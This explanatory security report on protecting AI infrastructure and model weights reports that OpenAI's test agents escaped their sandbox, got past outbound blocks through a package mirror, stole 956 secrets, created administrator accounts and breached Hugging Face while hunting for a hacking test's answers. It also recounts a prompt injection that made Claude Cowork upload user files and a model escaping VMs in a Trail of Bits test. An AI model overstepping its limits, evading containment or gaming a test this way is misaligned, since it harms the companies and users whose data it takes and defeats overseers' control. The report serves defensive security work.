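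The usual compromise is to install the patch on a few machines, watch them, and then patch the rest, keeping the old version ready in case the new one fails. How long to watch should depend on the flaw. If attackers are already exploiting it and can reach the system, the company may have time for only a few hours of testing. A bad patch may take a service down for a day, but nobody can retrieve stolen weights or private data.

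## From one gap to data and model weights

An unpatched flaw often lets an intruder into a machine with little of value on it. To reach model weights or a large store of private data, the intruder usually has to complete several further steps, each of which works only if the victim's systems meet certain conditions.

### The stages of an intrusion

To get in, an intruder needs either a gap they can reach from outside or a valid credential, which works even if the software has no flaws. Machines that process uploads are easy to reach because they are built to open files from strangers.

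The program that the intruder takes over often runs in a container with few privileges, so the intruder next tries to gain control of the whole machine. On Linux this means getting root access, the powers of the main administrator account. The intruder needs another flaw, such as one in the kernel that all the containers share, or a container with too much power over its host. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents used a recently disclosed vulnerability to get root access to a Linux machine underneath their test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

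Root access lets an intruder read the files and memory of every container on the machine and collect any credentials there. Those credentials are useful only if they still work and other systems accept them. OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including some that belonged to its security monitoring tool. An intruder may also be able to create new credentials, which cancelling the stolen ones does not prevent. In a separate test run, a model used leftover material from a signing key to create a new administrator credential.

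Lateral movement requires a network route to another machine, as well as a credential or flaw that works there. A stolen database password is useless if the intruder has no way to connect to the database. Cloud storage is often easier to reach, because many companies let it accept connections from anywhere on the internet. In that case, the intruder needs only the right key. The intruder may have to take over several machines in turn, looking for better credentials on each.

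An intruder who reaches the store needs an identity with permission to read the files. Default settings can grant that permission too widely. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running models. It found that custom training jobs ran under an identity that could, by default, read all the file storage and analytics data in the customer's project. According to SC Media, researchers with limited access to Vertex AI gradually mapped the environment and extracted images (packaged copies) of every model stored there. Google has since fixed the flaws.

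In the last stage, the intruder copies the files out. This requires an outbound connection and enough time to finish before someone cuts it. If the company encrypts the files, the intruder also needs the key.

Many intrusions skip some of these stages. An attacker with a stolen employee credential may never need to take over a machine, and one who breaks into an inference server may start close to the weights and the users' prompts.

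### How the Hugging Face intrusion spread

After OpenAI's agents left their test environment, their intrusion at Hugging Face went through most of these stages in three days, from July 11 to 13, 2026.

The agents could upload files because some Hugging Face users had accidentally published their credentials. One agent found 14 such credentials in a public dataset, according to OpenAI's technical report. These credentials gave the agents only ordinary user access, but that was enough to submit the datasets that made Hugging Face's servers leak credentials and run the agents' code.

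That code ran on 41 production servers. The agents probably exploited the same flaws on all of them, since servers that do the same job normally run the same software. They then got root access to at least one node, a machine in a cluster that can run many containers.

Hugging Face reported on July 16 that from there the agents collected cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI gives more detail about two of these clusters, which ran Kubernetes, a widely used program for scheduling containers. In one, the agents gained access equivalent to an administrator's. In the other, they started their own container with high privileges and access to the host machine's files.

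SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes most of the attacker's progress after entry to exposed service credentials, which programs use rather than people. It describes the methods as familiar and says the new element was an AI agent combining them without supervision. If so, a skilled human team could also have taken the same route through Hugging Face's systems, though perhaps not as quickly. Hugging Face's log of the attack contained more than 17,000 events.

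The agents took relatively little, given how much access they had. They downloaded four private code repositories, and Hugging Face found that they had also reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no evidence that they had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications, and it confirmed that its published software was clean. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data.

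Tampering and theft are different risks, however. Anyone may download Hugging Face's public models, so copying one does no harm, but changing one could harm everyone who uses it. Copying is also a risk for the private models that customers store there, and Hugging Face's July 16 disclosure left open whether the agents had copied any.

They had no obvious reason to look for models, since they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to a test of hacking ability (Fortune, 2026). An intruder with the same access who wanted to steal models would have searched elsewhere, so the short list of stolen items is a poor guide to what was within reach.

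### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, for more than 10,000 business customers. On October 6, 2026, it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. David (2026) explains in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the intruder had used them to read environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, from customers' evaluation jobs. Some customers had stored keys and tokens for other services in these variables. By mid-November, Fireworks had not said how the intruder got the internal credentials.

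The second breach began on October 23, when intruders attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach those machines and run their own program, which exposed more customer data, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks could have patched every machine it managed and still been open to this attack, because the provider also had access to them.

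Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Fireworks said the first breach involved account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) reports that the company said it had found no effect on its main inference and training products.

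"Incomplete models" could mean models that were still being trained or copies with some files missing. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news summary of Fireworks' notice, describes the weights of unfinished models, which suggests checkpoints from ongoing training runs. Those would probably run, although less well than the final versions. If the intruder instead got only some of a model's files, those files may be unusable. Either way, Fireworks specialises in open models, so many of the affected models were probably customers' modified versions of already public weights.

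Three of Fireworks' customers have traced their own losses to the company. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the intruders obtained AI assistant chat transcripts from less than 1% of Notion's workspaces (its customers' shared accounts). Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. Notion had sent the chats to Fireworks to be categorized for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. Notion deleted all its data from Fireworks on November 4, but intruders already had a copy.

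An intruder stole driver's licence records from Uber using a service provider's compromised credentials, according to an Uber notice described in Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026). TechCrunch identified the provider as Fireworks. The records were in cloud storage that Uber had set up for the provider. The intruder read them on October 7, a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse of its credentials and begun to contain it. Uber learned of the problem on October 9 and cut the connection. Early notices in three states listed about 7,870 people, but Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, puts the total above 149,000.

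The coding company Cursor had the longest chain of losses. It had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket (a cloud folder) containing records of past sessions with its coding agent. An intruder obtained the key and copied the records, according to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*. A small number of the records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. With these, the intruder got into some of the online tools Cursor's staff used, and from there into archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials.

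One stolen credential also let the intruder place a tampered copy of another company's coding extension on the servers that deliver extensions to Cursor's users. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. The intruder never reached the separate system that Cursor uses to release its own product.

Cursor's account mentions no software flaw. The key could only read the bucket, not change it, but this did not help because the danger lay in what the files contained. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three customers' losses. Neither Cursor nor Notion mentions weights among its losses.

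### Stealing data, weights or the use of a model

Data theft can succeed early in an intrusion because private data is in many places and even a partial theft, such as half of a collection of licence records, is harmful. But half the files of a large model are close to worthless, because every answer depends on calculations throughout the model. A thief who wants weights therefore has to find a complete copy, or all its parts, and keep the connection open until the transfer finishes.

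Adapters are an exception. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that adjusts a general model to a particular task. If the general model is public, a thief who has the adapter can combine the two to rebuild the customer's version. SC Media reports that the researchers who extracted models from Vertex AI also reached storage that held adapter files. For a company that fine-tunes open models, losing an adapter could be much more like data theft than like the theft of a frontier model, because the valuable part may be small enough to copy quickly.

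Criminals can also steal access to a model without copying it. Fireworks linked the first breach to a group that practises "LLMjacking", using a victim's credentials to run language models and selling the access. Greig reports that incident responders at Google saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations. LLMjacking is much easier than stealing weights because the criminals need only a working key and the victim pays for the chips.

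LLMjacking stops when the owner cancels the key, whereas stolen weights stay usable. A criminal who wants quick income has little reason to go to the trouble of stealing weights, but a foreign state or a rival developer might try.

### The public record of leaked weights

The best-known leak of model weights happened in early 2023. Meta gave its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights where anyone could download them. Meta released the next version openly that summer. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. In both cases the weights spread from copies the developers had shared, so nobody had to break into the developers' networks.

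Outside intruders have taken weights too. In October 2022, NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing and drawing, confirmed a break-in to its code repositories, and its specialised image-generating model circulated online afterwards. More recently, intruders took the "incomplete models" from Fireworks, which hosted them for others. As of early December 2026, no case appears to have become public in which an outside intruder stole the complete weights of a frontier language model from its developer.

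It is hard to know how reassuring that is. The public learns of a theft only if the company notices the intrusion, works out that the intruder copied weights, and then announces it. Working out what was copied can take weeks. In its first notice, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, but a month later it reported access to both. Notion first heard on November 2 that the intruders had reached only artificial test data, and learned four days later that they might have real customer data as well. A company's statement that it has found no evidence of stolen weights therefore means little until the investigation is over.

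Companies also have more reason to announce a loss of personal data than a loss of model weights. American states require them to notify people whose licence numbers are stolen, and much of what the public knows about Uber's loss comes from those notices. These laws protect personal information, so a company that loses only weights may have no similar duty to tell the public.

The Llama and Mistral leaks came to light because the people who took the models published them. A state that stole a model for its own use would have every reason to keep quiet, and the owner might not notice the theft because the original files would still be in place.

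If each theft had a 10% chance of becoming public, five thefts would all stay secret 59% of the time (0.9^5). If the chance were 80%, two thefts would both stay secret only 4% of the time. The lack of reports is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent thefts by people who publish or openly sell models, but it is compatible with several thefts by capable states.

The lack of reports also does not prove that developers' defences have worked, because it is unclear how many intruders have tried to take weights. The agents at Hugging Face were looking for test answers, and the group that Fireworks blamed for the first breach wanted access it could sell.

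## Isolating workloads and networks

An intruder who takes over a program can use only what that program can access. Engineers limit this access by isolating programs on the same machine from one another and by controlling which machines can connect to each other and to the internet.

### Levels of separation between programs

On an ordinary computer, the kernel gives each process its own memory, but processes under the same user account can usually open the same files. An intruder who takes over one process can often read the others' stored credentials without exploiting another flaw.

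A container also hides other programs' files, but a flaw in the shared kernel endangers every container on the machine (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). On July 19, 2026, OpenAI's test agents used a publicly known kernel flaw to get from one of the package mirror's containers to its host machine.

The software that sets up containers can fail too. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that became public in July 2025. A customer of a cloud service with shared GPU machines could have used it to take control of a whole machine and steal or alter other customers' data and models. Wiz recommends at least one stronger barrier in addition to the container, such as a virtual machine.

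A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An intruder who controls that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the host software that runs the VM. A micro-VM is a stripped-down version with few simulated devices, which leaves less code to attack. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon's cloud business uses a micro-VM system called Firecracker for two services that run customers' programs.

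gVisor offers a barrier between a container and a VM. It puts a substitute kernel between the container and the host's real one, handles most of the program's requests itself, and passes on only a limited set. The strictest option is a dedicated machine for each customer or task, although even dedicated machines usually share a network and a management system.

| Separation | What neighbours share | A single failure that can defeat it |
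|---|---|---|
| Process | Kernel, and often files | An overly broad file permission, or a kernel flaw |
| Container | Kernel | A kernel flaw, or a flaw in the container software |
| Container with gVisor | The parts of the host kernel that gVisor still uses | A flaw in a function that gVisor passes through |
| Virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | A flaw in the hypervisor or the host kernel's support for it |
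| Micro-VM | A smaller hypervisor, and hardware | The same kinds of flaw, with less code to search |
| Dedicated machine | Network, storage and management system | A stolen administrator credential |

### How well virtual machines hold

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) gives good reason to stop treating an escape from a VM as a remote risk, as engineers long have. A researcher at the security company asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model, to break out of an ordinary VM on a Linux computer. The model first attacked through a known flaw in the host's kernel. After the researcher installed every available update, the model escaped using flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux. When the researcher then rebuilt the VM software from the newest source code, the model found several zero-days and escaped again.

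Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first attempt crashed the host before it succeeded. The same model also attacked Firecracker and crashed the machine, but did not escape. The researcher thinks it might have with more time.

The test used one model on one computer with some processor protections turned off, so it does not give a general escape rate. But it suggests that a fully patched VM may contain a capable attacker for only hours. Replacing each VM after a short task helps, because the next attack has to start from the beginning. The company also needs network controls outside the VM in case the VM fails.

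### Why GPUs complicate isolation

A program that uses a GPU has to send requests to the GPU's driver, part of which runs inside the kernel. *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* (2025) attributes the steady stream of driver flaws to the drivers' size and complexity.

gVisor can't hide the driver from the program. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that it forwards GPU requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host almost unchanged. It blocks requests for features it does not support, but an intruder can still exploit a flaw in a supported feature. gVisor also works only with specific driver versions, so an operator may have to wait for a new gVisor release before installing a driver patch.

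A VM can have a whole GPU to itself, with its own copy of the driver. However, a GPU reads and writes the computer's memory directly, so a hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts which parts each device can reach. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes experiments contained this way, but treats direct GPU access as weakening the VM's boundary and notes that cloud providers avoid it for untrusted programs.

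In 2026, researchers got past the IOMMU with an attack called GPUBreach. Their unprivileged program caused errors in the GPU's memory, then exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take full control of the host, according to BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The IOMMU did not stop the attack because it has to let the GPU use the driver's own memory, which is where the researchers said they corrupted data (The Hacker News, 2026).

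The practical danger is uncertain. Google offered the researchers a $600 reward, but it sometimes pays $43,000 for a serious flaw in its Chrome browser. heise online's *GPUBreach* infers from this difference that Google does not rate the threat highly. The attack also depends on GDDR6 memory, which the largest data-centre GPUs do not use.

Sharing one GPU among several customers adds another risk. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides a chip into slices, each with its own memory and processing units, but containers on different slices still share the host's driver. *PAGE404* (2026) presents an attack on this arrangement that requires no administrator rights. NVIDIA also sells a version that gives each user a separate driver, but it does not work on ARM processors.

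A developer can avoid these problems by never running untrusted code on a machine that holds valuable weights. This leaves hardware idle, since seven small jobs that could have shared one GPU may each need their own.

### Segmentation and outbound rules

Isolation on one machine does little good if an intruder can connect to the next one. Segmentation divides the network so that control of one part does not give access to the rest. On an undivided network of 1,000 machines, an intruder who controls one machine can try to attack the other 999. If engineers divide the network into segments of 50, the intruder can try to attack the other 49 in that segment, plus any machines in other segments that the rules allow the compromised machine to reach.

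The safest rule between segments is default-deny, which blocks every connection except those on an approved list. Blocking only known dangers requires engineers to anticipate every danger. To write the approved list, a company has to know what its work depends on. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Network and Environment Pillar* recommends an inventory of approved systems and code sources. Without one, engineers will probably block something essential and then hurriedly fix it with a rule that is too broad.

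Default-deny matters most for outbound connections, because an intruder usually needs one to receive instructions and send out stolen files. But approving an address can permit more than engineers expect. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, an assistant that works on a user's files inside a VM. The VM could connect only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a malicious file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The outbound check allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

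Anthropic now rejects requests from the VM unless they carry that session's own credential. It concluded that approving an address grants access to every function available there, so the list of approved addresses also determines what an intruder can do.

### Counting indirect routes

A machine with no internet access can still send data out through another machine that has it. For many of OpenAI's research containers, the machine with access was the package mirror, which needed it to fetch new packages. Agents first used the mirror to reach an outside address on May 26, 2026, more than six weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face.

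On July 9, an agent gained root access to the VM underneath its sandbox (the isolated environment for its test) and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI reports that its outbound controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through the mirror, which the block on direct connections did not cover.

Some containers read web pages through a web cache. On May 26, agents in a separate experiment used this cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and start a program there that relayed their requests to other sites.

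Engineers can find such routes by listing every service that a machine may contact, then every service that those may contact, and so on until nothing new appears. If the internet is anywhere on the list, the machine has a possible route out. An experiment tracker that emails results to staff would provide such a route, as would a storage system that copies files to a public cloud. An intruder may still need a flaw in one of these services to use it as a relay, but is more likely to find one when there are many services.

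Removing unnecessary services can improve isolation more than adding another rule against direct connections. Suppose a machine can reach 12 services with internet access, and each has a 5% chance (an invented figure) in a given year of containing a flaw that turns it into a relay. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one service has such a flaw is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. With three services, it is about 14%.

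Some shared services can work without any outbound connection. For example, a separate system could fetch approved packages and copy them into a package mirror, so that an intruder who took over the mirror would have no outbound connection to use.

### Modal's platform and its customer's application

The intrusion at Hugging Face also involved a container whose isolation apparently held. A Modal customer had left an application online that was built to compile and run submitted code and did not require a login. The agents gained full control of the customer's container, but according to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, they did not compromise the platform or affect any other customer.

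Modal's chief technology officer gave the same account to Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*. OpenAI also found no compromise of the platform in its investigation, although its report quotes Modal's assurance on this point. The case is fairly weak evidence for the strength of Modal's barriers. The agents were trying to get a computer with internet access, and the container already gave them that, so they had little reason to attack the barriers.

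Isolation between customers also did not protect Hugging Face. The agents relayed traffic through the container, used it to download a private file, and connected it to Hugging Face's internal network with stolen credentials. Modal advises customers to require a login, limit which addresses can connect, and restrict outbound access to what the application needs. An outbound limit might have stopped the agents from using the container as a relay, even though the application had no login.

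### OpenAI's redesigned research environment

On July 20, OpenAI moved all programs in its research container system into micro-VMs and at first blocked all their outbound connections. It also cut off access to the package mirror, which it later removed.

The permanent design, which OpenAI was still putting in place when it published its report, is based on the assumption that an intruder may take over any program, service or machine. Code that OpenAI considers risky or untrusted, including code its models write, has to run in a VM-based sandbox, so a kernel flaw inside the sandbox no longer gives an intruder direct access to the host.

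Two sets of network controls limit where that code can connect, one at the sandbox and one across the whole cluster. An intruder who escapes from the VM is still subject to the cluster's controls. Those controls add less protection if they aren't independent of the sandbox's. For example, if the same administrator credential can change both sets, an attacker who steals it can disable both.

OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that these sandboxes can reach. High-risk programs may not access the internet, directly or indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached web pages for particular tasks. Other research programs may use this service to fetch live pages with case-by-case approval. The service probably needs the closest monitoring, since the old web cache was also supposed to be a controlled exception.

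The last change prevents programs and compromised services from creating new network paths, because a firewall is of little use against an intruder who can create a path around it. OpenAI added these controls in response to an incident on July 19, when agents with stolen cloud credentials created load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines, and may have exposed part of its research system.

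These measures address the failures well, but OpenAI's report gives no results from attempts to break the finished design. Trail of Bits' test suggests that the VM layer will sometimes fail, so security depends heavily on the cluster's network controls and on how few services an attacker can still reach.

### Weight enclaves

OpenAI's redesign mainly isolates risky code. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that also isolates the model weights, intended to meet SL5, RAND's highest security level. It is a preliminary draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. Its listed contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse all of it.

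In this design, a developer trains and internally uses its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to any outside network. The network can span several sites, including offices, through encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller, more strictly isolated areas for systems that need direct access to weights. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings take place there. The enclaves run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. AI models run their experiments elsewhere on the network, so they can't test their own code on the machines that hold the weights.

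An enclave exchanges data with the rest of the network because researchers have to send it code and receive answers. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Other routes in and out include the system that signs code, the people who approve it, and the disks that staff carry. A defender has to count these as well as network connections.

The rules would change how developers train models, because each enclave has to fit in a single facility and may not connect directly to another. Any transfer above the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make training across several sites infeasible, and offer a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. By comparison, machines in an ordinary run exchange updates 8,640 times a day if a training step takes ten seconds. The group is asking for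 evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe enough to relax the rule.

The SL5 network also contains nothing that the public can reach, so it suits a model that a developer keeps for its own research. It can't protect the many copies of a model that serves millions of users.

### What isolation costs

The delay from stronger isolation matters mainly for short jobs. Firecracker starts a VM in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box*. An extra 200 milliseconds makes no practical difference to a job that runs for an hour, but a 50-millisecond job would take five times as long. For such short jobs, *Sandlock* (2026) proposes a lighter barrier designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. It relies on restrictions built into Linux, so the job still shares the host's kernel.

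gVisor slows some operations more than others. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents in healthcare, puts the delay at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection, compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds that a model takes to respond. Reading files in sequence was about 20% to 40% slower. That hardly affected these agents, but it could matter for a program that reads large amounts of training data. GPU work loses almost no speed under gVisor, because gVisor forwards the requests to the driver with so little checking.

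Isolation can also make a product less reliable and harder to monitor. Anthropic originally ran all of Claude Cowork's agent inside the VM, and any failure at start-up left the product unusable. It later moved the agent's main program out of the VM and left inside only the code that the agent executes. Business customers' security software also could not monitor activity inside the VM. Anthropic lets these customers retrieve activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

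Some engineers object that strict isolation drives staff to work around it. A researcher who can't install a package in the secure environment may copy the data to a less secure one, which leaves the company worse off. There is little public evidence of how often this happens, but OpenAI's agents responded to a similar obstacle in much the same way. On May 8, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to get them by breaking through the package mirror, but failed.

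Strict limits can make work easier. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that they were less attentive the more requests they received. It then added a sandbox in which the agent could work freely within fixed limits, and requests fell by 84%. People have less reason to bypass a boundary if most of their work fits inside it. Before closing a risky route, a company should therefore find out who depends on it and give them a safe replacement, unless an intruder is already using the route.

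## Restricting credentials and access to weights

Isolation limits which systems an intruder can connect to, and credentials determine what the intruder can do on them. Intruders tend to look for credentials first because with a working one they don't need to find another software flaw, and their activity can look like ordinary work. Attackers can also collect credentials quickly. EconoTimes' *Google Details AI-Driven Theft of Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes one who did so with the help of an AI coding chatbot.

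### Passwords, tokens, machine identities and signing keys

A stolen password works until someone changes it, so companies usually add a second check. From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends requiring staff to use a hardware security key, a small physical device, whenever they access the weights or the code that protects them. Staff should have to use the key again if about a minute has passed since they last used it.

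An access token is a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password. Most systems accept a token from whoever holds it without a second check, so a stolen token can be more useful than a stolen password. The issuer can set a token to expire, but the default lifetime may be long. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI's package mirror issued tokens valid for a year to agents that had not logged in.

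A machine identity belongs to a computer or program rather than a person. The cloud platform automatically gives it temporary credentials, so engineers don't have to store a password on the machine. But the platform will often give those credentials to any program running there, including an intruder's. OpenAI's agents collected some of Hugging Face's machine credentials this way.

A system signs tokens with a signing key, and servers check the signature on each token, so anyone with the key can make a valid token for any user. OpenAI's agents stole the package mirror's signing key on July 13 and made themselves an administrator token. On July 19, agents in another test run used leftover key material that was in a part of the mirror anyone could read. OpenAI points out that these agents didn't need to leave a hidden program behind. To shut out an intruder who has the signing key, the company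 has to replace it, which also cancels the legitimate tokens made with it.

### A refused request and 956 secrets

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. At Hugging Face, it limited what one of OpenAI's agents could do after stealing a node's temporary credential. The agent could read information about that node and the pod (a small group of containers) on it, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and for the cluster's stored secrets, without anyone needing to notice the theft.

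However, other identities at Hugging Face had wider permissions. From another compromised worker, an agent used a program's token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the company's clusters. With that secret, it found about 54 places it might connect to and could view one cluster as an administrator, but not change it. An intruder on a machine can try every credential there, so a single identity with overly broad permissions can undo the benefit of restricting the others.

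Agents met much less resistance in OpenAI's own systems on July 19. They stole tokens for the company's build system, which tests and installs new code, from a compromised machine's disk. They also used cloud credentials to list and read 956 secrets in a central secrets manager, a service designed to store credentials safely. The secrets included master keys for the package mirror.

OpenAI does not explain why the stolen credentials could read so many secrets. The reason may be that build systems often have broad access because they install many other programs. If replacing each of the 956 secrets took half an hour, the cleanup would take one person about 12 working weeks, so a company with this many secrets needs a way to replace them automatically.

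### One shared key compared with 500 narrow keys

A company might run 500 data-processing jobs, each of which needs one storage folder. The simplest arrangement is to give every job the same key, which opens all 500 folders and never expires. The company could instead give each job its own identity and a key that opens only that job's folder and expires after 15 minutes, when the job automatically receives a new one.

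| | One shared key | 500 narrow keys |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a key, then loses access to the machine | 500 folders until someone revokes the key | One folder for at most 15 minutes |
| An intruder controls one job for ten days | 500 folders for ten days, and longer if nobody revokes the key | One folder for ten days |
| Jobs that stop when the company revokes the stolen key | 500 | 1 |
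| Jobs that could be behind a suspicious request in the logs | 500 | 1 |
| New keys the company must issue each day | None | 48,000 |

The short lifetime helps most against a thief who steals a key to use or sell later. It does little against an intruder who stays on the machine and collects each new key as it arrives, but the narrow permission still confines that intruder to one folder. Even in fifteen minutes, a thief copying 100 megabytes a second could take 90 gigabytes, which is larger than most collections of private text.

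Narrow keys are also easier to revoke. Engineers may hesitate to cancel a key if that will stop 500 jobs, especially when they only suspect a theft. Cancelling a key used by one job disrupts very little, so they can do it first and investigate afterwards.

The main drawback is that every job depends on the system that issues the keys. If it fails for more than 15 minutes, all 500 jobs lose access to their data. An intruder who controls it can issue keys for any folder, so it needs stronger protection than the jobs do. Keys that last an hour would reduce the risk from outages and might be a sensible compromise for less sensitive data.

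### Storing secrets and revoking them

Programmers often put credentials directly into code because it is the quickest way to get a program working. The credentials then go wherever the code goes, sometimes to a public website. Environment variables are somewhat better because they are separate from the code. But an intruder may be able to read them without taking over the program, as OpenAI's agents did with their malicious dataset at Hugging Face.

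A safer program uses its machine identity to fetch a secret from a secrets manager when needed, and never writes the secret to disk. This protects against leaked files more than against a full takeover, because an intruder who takes over the program can still request the same secret. The secrets manager must therefore also limit what each identity can read, as the 956 secrets illustrate.

When a credential leaks, the company must revoke it so that it stops working. Deleting the leaked copy is not enough. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) explains that in May 2026, LiteLLM's developers accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. They removed the file but left the key active. In October, an attacker used the key to obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories, then published a version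 of the software that stole credentials.

The malicious version of LiteLLM was available for about two hours, and people downloaded it about 49,000 times. It ran whenever the Python programming language started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Microsoft's analysis, *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026), attributes this to startup hooks, pieces of code that Python runs automatically. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the version on a computer with internet access to change every password and key the computer could reach. By late October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a resulting breach.

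About four and a half hours after the release appeared, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon cloud credentials could access. Most 15-minute tokens would have expired by then, although infected machines could have kept leaking new ones.

An earlier attack on LiteLLM, in March, also began with poor revocation. SOCRadar, a security company, traces it back through three software tools to one credential that had been replaced but not fully revoked. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that this attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

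Responders also have to look for new accounts. On July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, any of which might have kept working after the stolen credentials were canceled.

### Why gateways and experiment trackers are valuable targets

Model gateways store keys for several AI providers, so in 2026 attackers attacked LiteLLM gateways directly, as well as tampering with the software. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* describes a flaw that attackers could exploit in the gateway's default configuration without a credential.

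In August, Microsoft's researchers analysed a different set of attacks, in which intruders broke into exposed LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials, set up lasting access and installed cryptocurrency miners (Gund and Maniath, *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, 2026). *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* (Capstone Technologies Group) reports that the intruders exploited two flaws and took API keys, which programs use to call a provider's models. *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that Wiz's decoy servers also attracted credential thieves and cryptocurrency miners.

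Experiment trackers are attractive targets because they record where checkpoints are saved and usually run on a machine that can obtain cloud credentials. In 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in MLflow, a popular tracker, to make its server request cloud credentials and send them back. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the attacks began within hours of the flaw receiving a CVE number. By default, the server required no login for the vulnerable feature, and attackers could bypass a protection added in an earlier version.

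What an attacker gains from such an attack depends on the permissions of the tracker's machine identity. A tracker that only records the location of a checkpoint doesn't need permission to read it. If an administrator grants that permission anyway, perhaps so that staff can download checkpoints from the same web page, an attacker can use a flaw in the tracker to reach the weights. The equivalent precaution for a gateway is to use a separate provider key for each application, with a spending limit on each key.

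Spending limits matter because stolen model access is easy to sell. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for the credentials used in LLMjacking. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that thieves also set up proxy services, which pass other people's requests through the victim's account.

*Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on these thefts, gives a price of $60 for unlimited access and mentions half a million requests in eight hours. At that rate, about 17 a second, even a key that expired after 15 minutes would allow more than 15,000 requests. A spending limit would stop the thief sooner but might also cut off the victim's own applications.

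### Letting people use a model without reading its file

The public can use a model without being able to copy its weights, because users send text to an inference server and receive text back. RAND recommends restricting a developer's own staff in a similar way. From SL3 upwards, it recommends that nobody be able to read the weights file directly, except when working inside an isolated network from which people cannot remove electronic storage devices.

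Researchers who fine-tune a model need more than the text it generates, so RAND suggests giving them two functions. One runs data through the model and returns the output of its last layer, and the other passes corrections back through the model so that it can learn. Neither returns the weights. Such an interface needs careful review, because a function that looks harmless can leak the whole model. For example, if a function returns any single weight on request, someone can call it repeatedly until they have every weight.

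A narrow interface does little to protect the weights if researchers have their own copies. RAND's SL2 allows untracked copies as long as the same protections cover them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and staff cannot make additional copies. Public inference will still need many copies, so developers can probably cut the most copies in research and testing.

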